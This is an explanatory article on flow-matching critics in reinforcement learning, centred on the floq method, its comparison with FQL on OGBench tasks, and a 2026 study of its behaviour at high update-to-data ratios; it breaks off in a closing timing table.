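# Flow-matching critics in reinforcement learning and the 2026 Carnegie Mellon and Warsaw study

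## Background: learning values from moving targets

A flow-matching critic is a neural network that estimates how much reward an action will bring. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act from the rewards it receives. An ordinary critic computes its estimate in one pass through the network, while a flow-matching critic starts from a random number and moves it to the estimate in several small steps. On 4 March 2026, Bhavya Agrawalla and Aviral Kumar of Carnegie Mellon University and Michal Nauman of the University of Warsaw published *What Does Flow-Matching Bring to TD-Learning?*, and they presented it that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul. They found that when the agent reuses each new observation for many updates, flow-matching critics reach about twice the final performance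 of ordinary ones, with about a fifth of the interaction. They attribute the gain to the stepwise computation and to internal features that stay adaptable. Researchers had assumed in several earlier papers that it came from modelling the whole range of possible returns. A version listed at another conference, ICLR 2026, as *What Flow-Matching Brings to TD Learning?*, reports a five- to tenfold saving in interaction.

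### States, actions and values

At each step the agent observes a state s (for a simulated robot, its position and joint angles), picks an action a and receives a reward r, and the world moves to a new state s′. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. A good policy earns a large return, which is the sum of all later rewards, with each step of delay shrinking a reward by a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

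G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its face value.

The Q-function, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) gives the formal definitions. Nobody can write this function down for a robot in a maze, so a network called the critic learns to approximate it. A second network, the actor, holds the policy and learns to favour actions to which the critic assigns high values.

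As Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deconstructing Actor-Critic*, this division of labour lets the actor learn from stored experience generated by an earlier policy, because the critic can estimate the value of any action, including ones the agent did not take. However, the actor will also learn to favour actions whose value the critic overestimates.

### Where the moving targets come from

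The simplest way to train a critic would be to let each episode run to its end and fit the return that came out. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait that long. The return from one step equals the reward at that step plus γ times the return from the next step, so the true Q-function satisfies

Q(s,a) = E[r + γQ(s′,a′)],

where a′ is the action that the policy picks in s′ and E denotes an average over everything that could happen. TD learning puts the critic's own estimate on the right-hand side. For a single recorded step (s, a, r, s′) this gives the TD target

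y = r + γQ̄(s′,a′),

and training adjusts the critic so as to shrink the squared error (y − Q(s,a))². The bar marks a target network, a copy of the critic that lags behind it. Some methods freeze the copy and refresh it from time to time. In *floq* (2025), by Agrawalla, Nauman and colleagues, the paper that introduced the flow-matching critic analysed in the March study, the copy is a slow moving average of the critic's weights. Without the lag, every update to the critic would immediately shift the number it was being fitted to.

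Suppose a robot in a maze receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, γ is 0.99, and the critic initially outputs 0 everywhere. A recorded step far from the goal first yields the target −1 + 0.99 × 0 = −1. Once the critic has learned −1 for the neighbouring states, the same record yields −1 + 0.99 × (−1) = −1.99, and after another round about −2.97. If the goal is 100 steps away, the correct value is about −63, and the target approaches it over many rounds although the record stays the same. The policy is also changing, so a′ may differ from one round to the next.

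An image classifier does not have this problem, because a photograph of a cat keeps its label throughout training. The lagging copy slows the movement of the targets but cannot stop it, because the critic would never reach −63 if the targets stayed fixed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly states that target networks and related corrections reduce the instability of learning from another policy's data but do not eliminate it.

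### Recorded data, new data and reuse

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed set of recorded steps and cannot test actions itself. It typically fails by overestimating the value of actions that are not in the data. When the policy proposes such an action, the critic extrapolates too high a value, and no new trial corrects the error. Offline methods therefore penalise policies that stray far from the recorded behaviour.

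In online learning, the agent acts and gathers data while it trains. In one mixed setting, used in *Flow Q-Learning*, Park, Li and Levine (2025) trained a policy offline and then fine-tuned it with a modest amount of interaction. Another, online learning with prior data, starts with the recorded steps in the replay buffer (the agent's store of past experience) and adds new steps during training. The March study measured its twofold and fivefold gains in this last setting.

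The update-to-data (UTD) ratio, often called the replay ratio, is the number of gradient updates made for each new environment step. At a ratio of 64, most updates use data the network has already seen. On a physical robot, each environment step takes time and wears the hardware, while an extra update takes only computation, so a high ratio is attractive when data are scarce. It improves sample efficiency, meaning that the agent needs fewer environment steps to reach a given performance, but it does not reduce wall-clock training time. According to *R2R2* (2026), standard methods keep the ratio at 1 to avoid overfitting, whereas recent ones go to about 20.

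Heavy reuse causes problems that worsen as the ratio rises. The critic can overfit the early data, and because its targets contain its own estimates, errors feed into later targets and compound. The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) lists both problems, along with a progressive loss of the ability to learn. Each update can also change the policy, so more updates per step leave the buffer with fewer examples of what any one policy does, and the mix of data shifts faster. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) offers this explanation for why doubling the ratio hurt both variants of its method.

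The amount of reuse that helps depends on the task. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports that, in tests on Atari games, performance rose steadily with higher ratios on BankHeist, where rewards are sparser, but peaked at low ratios on Breakout and then fell.

### Loss of plasticity

Plasticity is a network's ability to keep fitting new targets after long training on old ones. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a number. They take the network's current outputs, add a random offset to each, train on these altered outputs for a fixed number of steps and record

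plasticity = (error before − error after) / error before.

A value near 1 means that the network still adapts freely, and a value near 0 that it has all but stopped.

A critic needs this ability more than most networks do because its targets keep changing. When the ability fades, signs usually appear inside the network. Neurons die, outputting zero for every input. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) notes that no gradient flows back through dead neurons, so training cannot easily revive them. The weights and the features (the outputs of the hidden layers) grow in norm, which is their length as vectors. The feature rank may also collapse, which means the features vary along fewer and fewer independent directions, until the last layer receives nearly the same input for quite different states.

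These changes can appear well before scores drop. In the experiments of *AltNet* (2025) with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm, the number of inactive neurons rose steadily and the rank fell, and the paper warns that performance can look stable at first. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the signs do not always appear together. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) says there is still no theoretical explanation for why plasticity fades.

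The usual remedies are normalization layers, which keep the network's internal signals at a steady scale; periodic resets, which give some or all of the weights new random values while keeping the stored data; and classification losses, which train the critic to choose among ranges of value instead of predicting a single number. *Plasticine* (2025), a software toolkit, includes many normalization and reset methods. Normalization works better as prevention, since *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) found that it may not undo the damage once many units have frozen or become copies of one another.

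Results published by Bordne and Biedenkapp in October 2026 suggest some caution about the whole diagnosis. They trained SAC on three simulated control tasks with added noise, at UTD ratios of 1, 4 and 8. Resets helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as observation noise increased, but combining resets with layer normalization did worse than resets alone at every level of that noise. In the hardest settings, the main failure was runaway value estimates in the critic, a different but related breakdown of TD learning, rather than a gradual loss of plasticity. A critic that keeps learning at a high UTD ratio may therefore have kept its plasticity, or may only have avoided runaway values, and distinguishing the two requires experiments on the features themselves, not just a final score.

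### Average returns and whole distributions

Suppose action A always brings a return of 10, and action B brings either 0 or 20 with equal probability. Both average 10, so an ordinary critic gives them the same value, and an agent that maximizes only expected return has no reason to prefer either.

Distributional reinforcement learning also trains the critic to represent the spread of returns, which here is a single spike at 10 for A and two spikes, at 0 and 20, for B. If the policy's next action is B, an expected-value backup averages the sampled values and trains the critic towards a TD target of r + 10γ. A distributional backup keeps the samples separate, so the target is sometimes r and sometimes r + 20γ.

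It is not obvious why predicting a whole distribution should help an agent that then ranks actions by their averages. One common argument is that predicting the distribution is a richer task, so the network learns better features. This argument is about training rather than decisions, and it may hold for some kinds of critic but not others.

### Flow matching, for pictures, actions and values

Researchers first developed flow matching to generate images and video. Training begins with a pair: an array of random noise x₀ and a real image x₁. A straight line joins them, and a point on it at time t, between 0 and 1, is

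xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tx₁.

Moving along this line from noise to image in one unit of time requires a constant velocity of x₁ − x₀. The network receives xₜ and t and is trained to predict that velocity. For a single pixel with noise value −0.4 and image value 0.8, the point a quarter of the way along is −0.1 and the correct velocity is 1.2. This is ordinary regression over many pairs of noise and image and many values of t. The learned function is called the velocity field.

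To make a new image, a flow model starts from fresh noise, evaluates the velocity field, moves a small distance in the direction it gives, and repeats until t reaches 1. The steps must be small because lines from many pairs cross the same region, and the network can only learn the average of their velocities there. From pure noise, a single jump at the average velocity would land on something like the average of all training images, a blur. As the point moves, fewer images remain plausible endpoints and the velocity becomes more specific. According to Nahim and colleagues, flow models often need one to five steps, while diffusion models, an older family that removes noise gradually along a random path, need tens or hundreds.

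Most work on flow matching in reinforcement learning applies it to policies, where the endpoint of the line is an action. A conventional policy draws actions from a bell curve. If the data show some robots passing an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the curve's peak may fall in the middle, toward the obstacle. A flow can represent both routes. Flow Q-learning (FQL), by Park and colleagues, trains a flow policy to imitate the recorded actions, then trains a second, one-step policy to choose high-value actions while staying close to the first. Its critic is an ordinary one, called monolithic in the March study, which computes a value in one forward pass and is trained on squared TD error.

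A flow-matching critic applies the same method to a value. It moves a single number along a line that ends at a TD target. Training images and recorded actions stay fixed, but TD targets drift, so the velocity field has to keep learning new endpoints. The critic floq has this design. Agrawalla and colleagues built it on FQL and kept FQL's way of training the policy, so comparing floq with FQL largely compares their critics.

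A flow model turns random numbers into samples from a distribution, but a flow-matching critic does not necessarily learn the distribution of returns. The *floq* paper defines the training target as a single averaged number, which the flow should reach from every starting point. Nahim and colleagues nevertheless describe floq as representing the distribution of returns. The difference matters for explaining floq's success, because a critic that learns only an average cannot owe its gains to knowledge of the spread.

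### OGBench

The main test bed is OGBench (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), which consists of simulated environments and 85 recorded datasets. In the maze tasks, the agent steers a four-legged "ant" with 8 controllable joints, or a humanoid with 21, to a goal location. In antsoccer the ant has to dribble a ball, and in the cube tasks a robot arm moves and stacks blocks. The recordings show general activity rather than the test tasks. In the standard maze datasets, for instance, a noisy expert moves between random goals, and in the cube datasets a scripted arm picks up random blocks and puts them down elsewhere. The agent must combine parts of these recordings to solve a test task.

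OGBench originally gave the agent a different goal in each test. The variants relevant here fix one goal and relabel the recorded data with rewards for it. In the mazes and antsoccer, every step earns −1 until the agent succeeds. In the cube tasks, the penalty equals the number of unfinished subtasks. Each environment has five such tasks, including one default. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) still uses these variants, with 50 in its standard evaluation set alone.

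The score is the success rate, the percentage of test episodes in which the agent reaches the goal. A maze run counts as a success if the body ends up close enough to the goal location, in any posture, and a cube only has to be in the right place, facing any direction. Success rates are easy to compare, but they measure a critic only indirectly, through the policy that learned from it. A critic can badly misjudge the size of returns and still produce a policy with a high success rate if it ranks actions correctly.

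OGBench's teleport mazes also involve luck. A black hole sends the agent to one of three exits at random, and one exit is a dead end, so a method that learns only from lucky trips will overestimate the value of entering the black hole. Most of the other robot tasks have no such randomness. In the humanoid, antsoccer and cube environments, the same action in the same state always has the same result, so any spread in returns must come from randomness in the policy.

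## How a flow-matching critic computes and learns a value

Agrawalla and colleagues first released floq in September 2025 and published the final version at ICLR 2026. They wanted TD learning to make better use of large networks, since adding layers to a critic often helps little and can make training unstable. Language models and image generators do benefit from size. Both build their output in many small stages, and training corrects a language model at each word it predicts and an image generator at each level of noise it removes.

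The loss for an ordinary critic applies only to its final output. This is true even if the critic is a residual network (ResNet), which computes in stages, with each block of layers adding an adjustment to the previous block's output. Agrawalla and colleagues therefore hypothesized that critics would benefit from dense supervision, which means training the network at all intermediate points of the computation.

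### From noise to a value

The network in floq takes four inputs: the state s, the action a, a time t between 0 and 1, and a current number x. It outputs a velocity v(x, t | s, a), the speed and direction in which x should move. To obtain a value, the program draws a starting number z uniformly from a range between l and u, in symbols z ~ Unif[l, u]. It then sets x₀ = z and takes K steps of equal length (the Euler method):

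xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (1/K) · v(xₖ, k/K | s, a), for k = 0, 1, …, K − 1.

The last step produces a sample of the value of (s, a). All K steps use the same weights, so increasing K adds computation but no parameters. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, whereas the critics in an ensemble compute in parallel and the agent averages their outputs.

### Training towards a moving endpoint

For one recorded step (s, a, r, s′), an update of the critic goes like this:

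1. The policy picks an action a′ for the next state s′.
2. The target network, the slow-moving copy of the critic, starts from m random numbers and carries each of them through all K steps. This gives m value samples q₁, …, qₘ for (s′, a′).
3. The program averages the samples into one TD target, y = r + γ(q₁ + … + qₘ)/m.
4. It draws a new starting number z from Unif[l, u] and a random time t, and computes the point xₜ = (1 − t)z + ty on the straight line from z to y.
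5. It adjusts the weights to bring the network's velocity at that point closer to the line's constant velocity, y − z.

The loss is the squared error, averaged over recorded steps, starting numbers and times:

L_floq = E[(v(xₜ, t | s, a) − (y − z))²].

Suppose the reward is −1, γ is 0.99, and the target network returns two samples, −48 and −52. Their average is −50, so y = −1 + 0.99 × (−50) = −50.5. If the starting number is z = −90.5, the velocity to learn is −50.5 − (−90.5) = 40. At t = 0.5 the point on the line is −70.5, and the network should output 40 there too. Once it outputs 40 along the whole line, four steps of 10 go from −90.5 to −80.5, −70.5, −60.5 and finally −50.5.

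In the main text of the March study, Agrawalla and colleagues reverse the two weights in xₜ, writing tz + (1 − t)y. That would put the target at t = 0, where the integration starts with noise. Their appendix has the correct order.

The weight update needs the network's output at only one point on the line, so no gradient passes back through a chain of steps. Nahim and colleagues call this kind of training simulation-free and consider it one of the main attractions of flow matching. A critic gets only part of the benefit, because floq has to run the target network through all its steps to compute y, the end of the line. For an image generator, that endpoint comes from the training data.

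### The distributional version

A distributional backup skips the averaging. It takes a single sample q from the target network and uses

The critic learns from the target Z = r + γq. Training fits the velocity v(xₜ, t | s, a) to Z − z at the interpolated point xₜ = (1 − t)z + tZ by minimizing the loss L_dist = E[(v(xₜ, t | s, a) − (Z − z))²].

In the example, the endpoint is −48.52 in some updates and −52.48 in others, so the velocity to learn from a start of −90.5 is 41.98 or 38.02. As with images, the network learns an average velocity near the start of the line and a more specific one near the end. A well-trained flow therefore sends some starting numbers to −48.52 and others to −52.48. The target network passes this spread on to the next backup, and over many backups the spread grows into the distribution of returns. The critic in *Unleashing Flow Policies with Distributional Critics*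 (2025) is one of several designed to learn this distribution.

At every backup, floq averages eight samples by default, which reduces the variance to an eighth of a single sample's. The target y still varies from one update to the next if the policy or the environment is random, because the next state and the action a′ are single draws.

### A single ideal step is already exact

What do the steps add? Suppose that y is fixed and that the network fits its training targets perfectly. A point x that lies at time t on a line towards y must have started from z = (x − ty)/(1 − t). Putting this into y − z gives the ideal velocity field,

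v*(x, t) = (y − x)/(1 − t),

the remaining distance divided by the remaining time. At x = −70.5 and t = 0.5 it gives 20/0.5 = 40, as in the example.

At t = 0 the formula gives y − z, so one step of length 1 moves z to z + (y − z) = y. Four or eight steps give the same result. One step is also enough when the targets are random, if the goal is their average. At t = 0 the network's input is only z, which carries no information about y, so its best prediction is E[y] − z and a single step gives E[y], the same value an ordinary critic is trained to predict.

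So extra steps can help only if the real network doesn't match the ideal field exactly, or if learning velocities for all values of t improves the network in some other way. In the March study, Agrawalla and colleagues argue that both are true, because later steps dampen earlier errors and the training makes the features more adaptable.

Their 2025 explanation was that taking several steps can give the critic more capacity. If the paths from noise to value bend, the network has to compute a different velocity at each step, and K steps can express a more complicated function than one. If every path is straight, the network can output one constant velocity per path and gains nothing over an ordinary critic. Agrawalla and colleagues plotted the paths of a trained critic on a task with two cubes and found that they bent, often overshooting early and correcting later. These plots are consistent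 with the capacity explanation but don't establish it, because the ideal paths for a fixed target are straight, so a bend is also a sign of imperfect fit.

A more direct test in the same paper removed the steps. The team trained a version of floq at t = 0 only and let it take a single step. This version can solve its task by computing an ordinary value and subtracting z, so whatever it gains over FQL, the baseline with a monolithic critic, cannot come from stepwise computation. The success rates, in per cent, were:

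| Task | FQL | One step, trained at t = 0 only | Full floq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid maze, medium | 58 | 94 | 98 |
| Humanoid maze, large | 14 | 49 | 56 |
| Ant maze, giant | 11 | 39 | 86 |
| Two cubes | 36 | 38 | 72 |

In the humanoid mazes, the one-step version achieved most of the gain. Agrawalla and colleagues suggest that each starting number creates a slightly different prediction problem, and that training on all of them improves the features. In the other two tasks, most of the gain required training at all flow times and using several steps. The comparison somewhat favours the full version, because the team picked the best of three values of K for it.

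### Making the network use its extra inputs

The first, plain version of floq did no better than an ordinary critic. The network learned to ignore x and t, and the flow collapsed into a monolithic critic. Changing the inputs and the noise range prevented this.

The network receives the current number x as a histogram. The program centers a bell curve on x, with a default standard deviation of 16, and records how much of the curve falls into each bin. In TD learning, the values start near 0 and may reach −100 or beyond, and x grows in magnitude with them. Feeding x in directly would therefore produce large gradients late in training, whereas the histogram's bins always add up to 1. Rescaling x to between 0 and 1 helped on some tasks, but the histogram generally did best, and wide bell curves worked better than narrow ones.

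The network receives the time t as a Fourier embedding, a list of 64 numbers built from waves of different frequencies. This gives the network clearly different inputs for two nearby times. When the team fed in t as a single number instead, success rates dropped considerably on several tasks.

The range of the starting noise also matters. If u − l is small, x hardly varies and the network can ignore it. If the range lies far from the targets, every velocity is large and points the same way. Agrawalla and colleagues set u to the highest possible value, usually 0, and make u − l a fraction κ (0.1 by default) of the distance between the lowest and highest possible values. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, values lie between −100 and 0, so the noise comes from −10 to 0. (The starting number −90.5 in the example would need a much wider range.) This range overlaps with the targets early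 in training, when value estimates are still near 0, but a later target of −50.5 lies well outside it.

Success usually peaked when the range had an intermediate width. In the medium humanoid maze, the paths also bent more as the range widened, and strongly bent paths are hard to follow in a few steps. The team recommends trying κ = 0.1 and 0.25.

Agrawalla and colleagues tested 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps (K) and chose 8 as the default. More steps generally helped, with diminishing returns, but in the giant ant maze 8 and 16 steps did worse than 4. They suspect overfitting when the targets are computed with too many steps, and they saw unstable TD errors in such runs. This suggests that extra steps do more than add optional capacity, so K still has to be chosen by trial and error.

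### FQL, and how the policy uses the critic

floq keeps the policy from FQL, which has to choose high-value actions while staying close to the recorded behaviour. Training a single flow policy to do both would require passing the gradient of the value back through every step the flow takes to produce an action. *Unleashing Flow Policies with Distributional Critics* describes this procedure as unstable.

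Park and colleagues avoid this by letting only the one-step policy μ learn from the critic. It turns a noise vector ε into an action in a single pass, and training minimizes

E[−Q(s, μ(s, ε)) + α‖μ(s, ε) − μ_flow(s, ε)‖²].

The first term rewards actions that the critic rates highly, and the second penalizes distance from the action that the imitating flow policy, μ_flow, would produce from the same noise. The weight α balances the two terms. In the offline experiments with floq, it ranged from 10 in the ant mazes to 1,000 in the puzzles. *GoldenStart* (2026) notes that the one-step policy also acts quickly, because it needs no iteration when choosing an action.

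To improve the policy, the program needs to know how the value changes with the action. With floq as the critic, that would again mean sending gradients through K steps. Agrawalla and colleagues apply Park's remedy to the critic by training an additional network, the distilled critic, which takes s and a and outputs a value in one pass. Its loss is the squared difference between its output and floq's for a random starting number, so it learns the average of floq's outputs over starting numbers. They then train the policy on the distilled critic alone.

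The distilled critic is a plain network with three hidden layers of 512 units, yet it represents the values well enough to guide the policy to floq's scores. A monolithic network evidently has enough capacity to represent useful values for these tasks. FQL's critic seems to have trouble reaching them through TD learning, which trains it on its own estimates. Distillation is easier because the critic only has to copy another network's output.

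Another experiment supports the same conclusion. The team kept 8 steps for computing TD targets but used fewer for the values that the distilled critic copies. This changed performance little, while using fewer steps for the targets had a much larger effect.

### Results on 50 offline tasks

Agrawalla and colleagues tested floq on 50 OGBench tasks, five in each of ten environments, with three training runs per task. Besides the mazes, antsoccer and cubes, the environments include "scene", in which the robot arm handles several household objects, and puzzles, in which it presses buttons on a grid. Both FQL and floq trained for 2 million updates. The table gives average success rates in per cent. An asterisk marks the environments the team classed as hard because FQL scored below 50 per cent there.

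| Environment | FQL | floq, default settings | floq, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze, large | 83 | 91 | 91 |
| Ant maze, giant* | 27 | 36 | 51 |
| Humanoid maze, medium | 69 | 82 | 82 |
| Humanoid maze, large* | 16 | 28 | 28 |
| Antsoccer | 61 | 65 | 65 |
| One cube | 94 | 98 | 98 |
| Two cubes* | 25 | 47 | 47 |
| Scene | 57 | 58 | 58 |
| Puzzle, 3×3* | 29 | 37 | 37 |
| Puzzle, 4×4* | 9 | 21 | 28 |
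| **All ten** | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| **Five hard ones** | 21 | 34 | 38 |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of nearly 1.8 times, which is the ratio of 38 to 21 on the hard environments with K and κ tuned for each environment. With the default settings, the ratio on those environments is about 1.6, and over all 50 tasks with tuned settings it is about 1.25. Choosing environments where the baseline did badly also tends to raise the ratio. The improvement still looks solid, because floq's average was higher in all ten environments and the confidence intervals for the overall scores did not overlap.

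The gain was uneven within environments. On the default task in the giant ant maze, tuned floq scored 86 per cent, while FQL scored below 15. On another task in the same maze, floq scored 17 and FQL 31, with large variation between runs. The team had tuned α, K and κ on the default tasks. On those ten tasks, tuned floq averaged 66 and FQL 44, a wider gap than across all 50 tasks. This matters for the March study, which used only default tasks.

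Changes outside the critic can also raise these scores. DSRL, which uses an ordinary critic and adjusts the noise fed into a diffusion policy, averaged only 38 on the default tasks but beat tuned floq 37 to 19 on the 4×4 puzzle.

The team also continued training online for 2 million steps after 1 million offline updates. Floq matched or beat FQL on each of the ten default tasks. On the hardest tasks, it started online training with a better policy and kept its lead.

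### Larger monolithic critics and ensembles

Since floq does more computation per value than FQL, its gain might come from the computation alone. Agrawalla and colleagues tested FQL with ensembles of 2, 4 and 8 critics. The ensembles helped modestly, but even eight critics fell short of floq with eight steps. The team calls the eight-critic comparison matched in computation, because both methods run a four-layer network eight times to produce a value. This is true for one value sample, but a TD target in floq averages eight samples and so takes 64 runs. The eight-critic ensemble, however, had eight times as many weights to train.

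They also replaced FQL's critic with ResNets of up to 32 layers in the large humanoid maze and the giant ant maze. Some did much better than the plain network. In the humanoid maze, a ResNet with the same number of layers as the original critic raised the success rate from 14 to 35 per cent, although with a standard deviation of 19 points. In the ant maze, a 16-layer ResNet reached 46 per cent, compared with 11 for the plain critic. The best ResNets still scored below floq at equal depth of computation, and the version with two 16-layer blocks scored 0 per cent in both mazes.

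The ResNet results make it unlikely that depth alone accounts for floq's lead. They also show that FQL's plain critic is a weak baseline in these two mazes, since a better monolithic design closes part of the gap.

### The cost of an update

With the default settings, each TD target takes 64 evaluations of the target network, compared with one for an ordinary critic. Another eight evaluations produce a value for the distilled critic to copy. Training time grows by much less than the number of evaluations because a graphics processor can handle the eight starting numbers in parallel, although the K steps have to run one after another.

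Agrawalla and colleagues report that 2 million updates in the large humanoid maze took about 14,000 seconds (4 hours) with FQL and 50,000 seconds (14 hours) with floq using eight steps. In the giant ant maze, the times were 10,000 and 45,000 seconds. With two cubes, floq took about 1.9 times as long as FQL. The team used a smaller two-layer network there because the four-layer one was unstable. Even with a single step, floq took 1.5 to 2 times as long as FQL, partly because of the distilled critic and the extra samples.

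These ratios determine whether fewer environment steps also mean less computing. For online training, the team chose 4 flow steps in the giant ant maze and 16 in the large humanoid maze. In the offline timings, floq took 3 times as long as FQL with 4 flow steps and 5.6 times as long with 16. If those ratios hold online and both methods use the same UTD ratio, a fivefold saving in environment steps would shorten total update time in the ant maze and slightly lengthen it in the humanoid maze.

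## Benchmark evidence: what was doubled and what was five times faster

The twofold and fivefold figures come from one experiment in the March study. The team trained floq and FQL on four OGBench tasks, using recorded data plus 200,000 new environment steps, and varied the number of updates after each new step. If a flow-matching critic handles moving targets better than a monolithic critic, it should gain more from extra updates and stay stable when there are very many.

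### From RLPD to the tested agents

The experiment started from RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), an online method that adds recorded data to soft actor-critic. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) reported in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* that it could improve on existing approaches by a factor of 2.5. RLPD has no separate offline phase, so the agent starts with untrained networks and learns from recorded and new data together.

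*SERL* (2024) presents a software suite for training robots that builds on RLPD. RLPD's main changes to soft actor-critic, as *SERL* lists them, are to make many updates per environment step, draw half of each training batch from the recordings and half from new experience, and put layer normalization in the critic. According to Ball and colleagues, layer normalization limits how extreme the critic's values can become for unfamiliar actions. Offline methods often lower the values of such actions instead, which discourages exploration once the agent is online.

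RLPD also trains a large ensemble of critics, such as the ten in RLinf's documentation page *Reinforcement Learning with Prior Data (RLPD)*. Each TD target uses only one or two of them, picked at random, as a further guard against overestimation.

The March team replaced RLPD's bell-curve policy with the policy training from FQL because they needed flow policies to make any real progress on the OGBench tasks. The flow policy also needed FQL's behaviour-cloning term, the penalty with weight α that keeps actions close to the recorded ones. With that term, the team found that they didn't need the fixed half-and-half batches. Instead, they load all the recordings into the replay buffer at the start, add new steps as they arrive, and draw batches from the whole buffer.

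This makes new experience rare at first. With a million recorded steps, 20,000 new ones would make up about 2 per cent of an average batch, and 200,000 about 17 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under RLPD's rule. The university lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning with Prior Data (RLPD)* describe RLPD as fairly insensitive to the mixture, so the change may hardly affect scores, but both critics train mostly on old recordings.

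The team also dropped the large ensemble because they saw no significant overestimation, even at high UTD ratios. Both critics keep layer normalization. The giant ant maze settings also include clipped double Q-learning, which trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target.

FQL received the same changes, which the team says substantially improved both methods. The baseline is therefore RLPD rebuilt around FQL, with a monolithic critic. This comparison is much fairer than one between floq and the original RLPD, where a better policy could have produced the whole gain.

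### How the team tuned the two methods

For each method, the team searched evenly spaced values of α within 20 of the best offline value. This may have suited floq better in the medium humanoid maze, where the best offline value was 30 for both methods, so the search stopped at 50. When Agrawalla and colleagues tuned the methods for online fine-tuning in 2025, they chose 30 for floq in this maze and 80 for FQL. Those agents had first trained offline, so 80 isn't necessarily right for the newer experiment, but it was outside the search range. In the other three tasks, the range covers the 2025 choices for both methods.

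The remaining settings come from the 2025 fine-tuning experiments. They include the number of flow steps, which the team had tuned for each environment (8 in the medium humanoid maze and antsoccer). FQL's critic has no such setting, so floq had one more setting tuned in its favour.

### Results at different UTD ratios

The four locomotion tasks were the default ones in the medium humanoid maze, the large humanoid maze, antsoccer and the giant ant maze. The team left out the cube, puzzle and household scene tasks.

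The UTD ratio ranged from 1 to 128. Since every run had 200,000 environment steps, the number of updates varied greatly:

| UTD ratio | Updates in a full run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 |
| 8 | 1.6 million |
| 32 | 6.4 million |
| 64 | 12.8 million |
| 128 | 25.6 million |

At a ratio of 1, neither method made meaningful progress. This is unsurprising because the 2025 offline experiments used ten times as many updates, 2 million.

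At ratios of 8 and above, floq learned faster than FQL and ended with a higher success rate in most of the four environments. It remained stable at 128, the highest ratio tested. FQL occasionally matched floq's final success rate at 64 or 128, but its learning was generally less stable.

FQL's late catch-up complicates the plasticity explanation. If its critic had simply lost the ability to learn, more updates should not have helped. Where FQL caught up, slow learning must explain at least part of its deficit at lower ratios. The instability fits a loss of plasticity better, although success rates alone can't identify the cause.

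The March team's remark about overestimation counts against runaway values as the cause, but they give no measurements to support it. The behaviour-cloning term may also have limited the values, since it keeps the policy close to actions that the data cover.

Floq's distilled critic is also a plain network trained on moving targets, and it evidently tracks them well enough to guide a stable policy at a ratio of 128. Moving targets therefore can't be the whole problem for a monolithic network, unless TD targets change more abruptly than the distilled critic's targets do.

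### What doubled

The doubled quantity is the success rate after 200,000 environment steps. (The March study's text speaks of final return, but its plots show success rates. Doubling a return would mean little in these tasks, where every step before success earns −1.)

"Final" here means after 200,000 steps, a tenth of the online training in the 2025 experiments. In their ICML slides, Agrawalla and colleagues more precisely call the measure success with limited data. An agent that learns faster will be ahead at an early cut-off even if a slower one would eventually reach the same level. The experiment shows a lead at 200,000 steps, but not how much of it would remain after 2 million.

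The study also reports the factor of two only "on many tasks" of the four tested, and it shows the results as curves without a table of final scores. The average factor across all four could be lower than two, particularly at the highest ratios, where FQL sometimes caught up.

Some of floq's lead may have little to do with reuse. On three of these four tasks, floq had already beaten FQL by a wide margin offline. The online agents start with the same recordings in their buffers, so part of that offline advantage probably carries over. On the fourth task, antsoccer, the two methods had tied offline at 49 per cent. An online lead there would be better evidence that heavy reuse itself favours floq, but the study does not give its factors for each task.

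The restriction to default tasks also matters. In the medium humanoid maze, floq had a large offline lead on the default task, but Agrawalla and colleagues found the two methods within 2 points of each other on three of the other four tasks. A factor measured on the default task may therefore be a poor guide to other goals in the same maze.

### What was five times faster

To measure sample efficiency, the team counted the environment steps each method needed to reach 75 per cent of the best final performance. They capped this count at 100,000 steps, half the length of a run.

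Suppose the best final success rate on a task is 80 per cent, so the threshold is 60 per cent. If floq reaches the threshold after 20,000 steps and FQL never does, finishing at 40 per cent, FQL is assigned the cap of 100,000 steps and the ratio is five. For the same two runs, a cap of 200,000 steps would give a ratio of ten, and without a cap the ratio would be undefined.

In such cases the result is a lower limit on the saving, since a larger cap could only increase floq's advantage. The number five therefore depends partly on where the team set the cap and is not an estimate of how long FQL would have needed.

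The example assumes one threshold for both methods, but the study's definition leaves unclear whether "best" refers to the better method or to each method's own best result. If each method is measured against its own best, FQL would need only 30 per cent in the example and could reach that early despite its poor final score. If both are measured against the better method, the two headline figures largely describe the same gap between learning curves. A method that never rises above half of its rival's final success cannot reach the 75 per cent threshold, so a twofold lead in success pushes FQL's count to the cap.

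Agrawalla and colleagues claim the fivefold saving, like the gain in final performance, for many tasks but not all. They gave a higher range of 5 to 10 times in the ICLR workshop version, but a change of cap or threshold could move the ratio by that much, so the range is no reason to expect more than the March figure.

### Environment steps and hours

In their lay summary on the ICML page, Agrawalla and colleagues say the improvements make reinforcement learning systems "faster to train". Training takes fewer environment steps, but not necessarily fewer hours.

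The table scales up the offline timings from Agrawalla and colleagues to a full run at a UTD ratio of 128, using the flow steps chosen for online training. Those timings cover three of the four environments. The table excludes robot simulation time. The last column shows the update time if floq needed only a fifth of the environment steps.

| Task | FQL, full run | floq, full run | floq, a fifth of the steps |
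|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid maze, medium | 43 hours | 107 hours | 21 hours |
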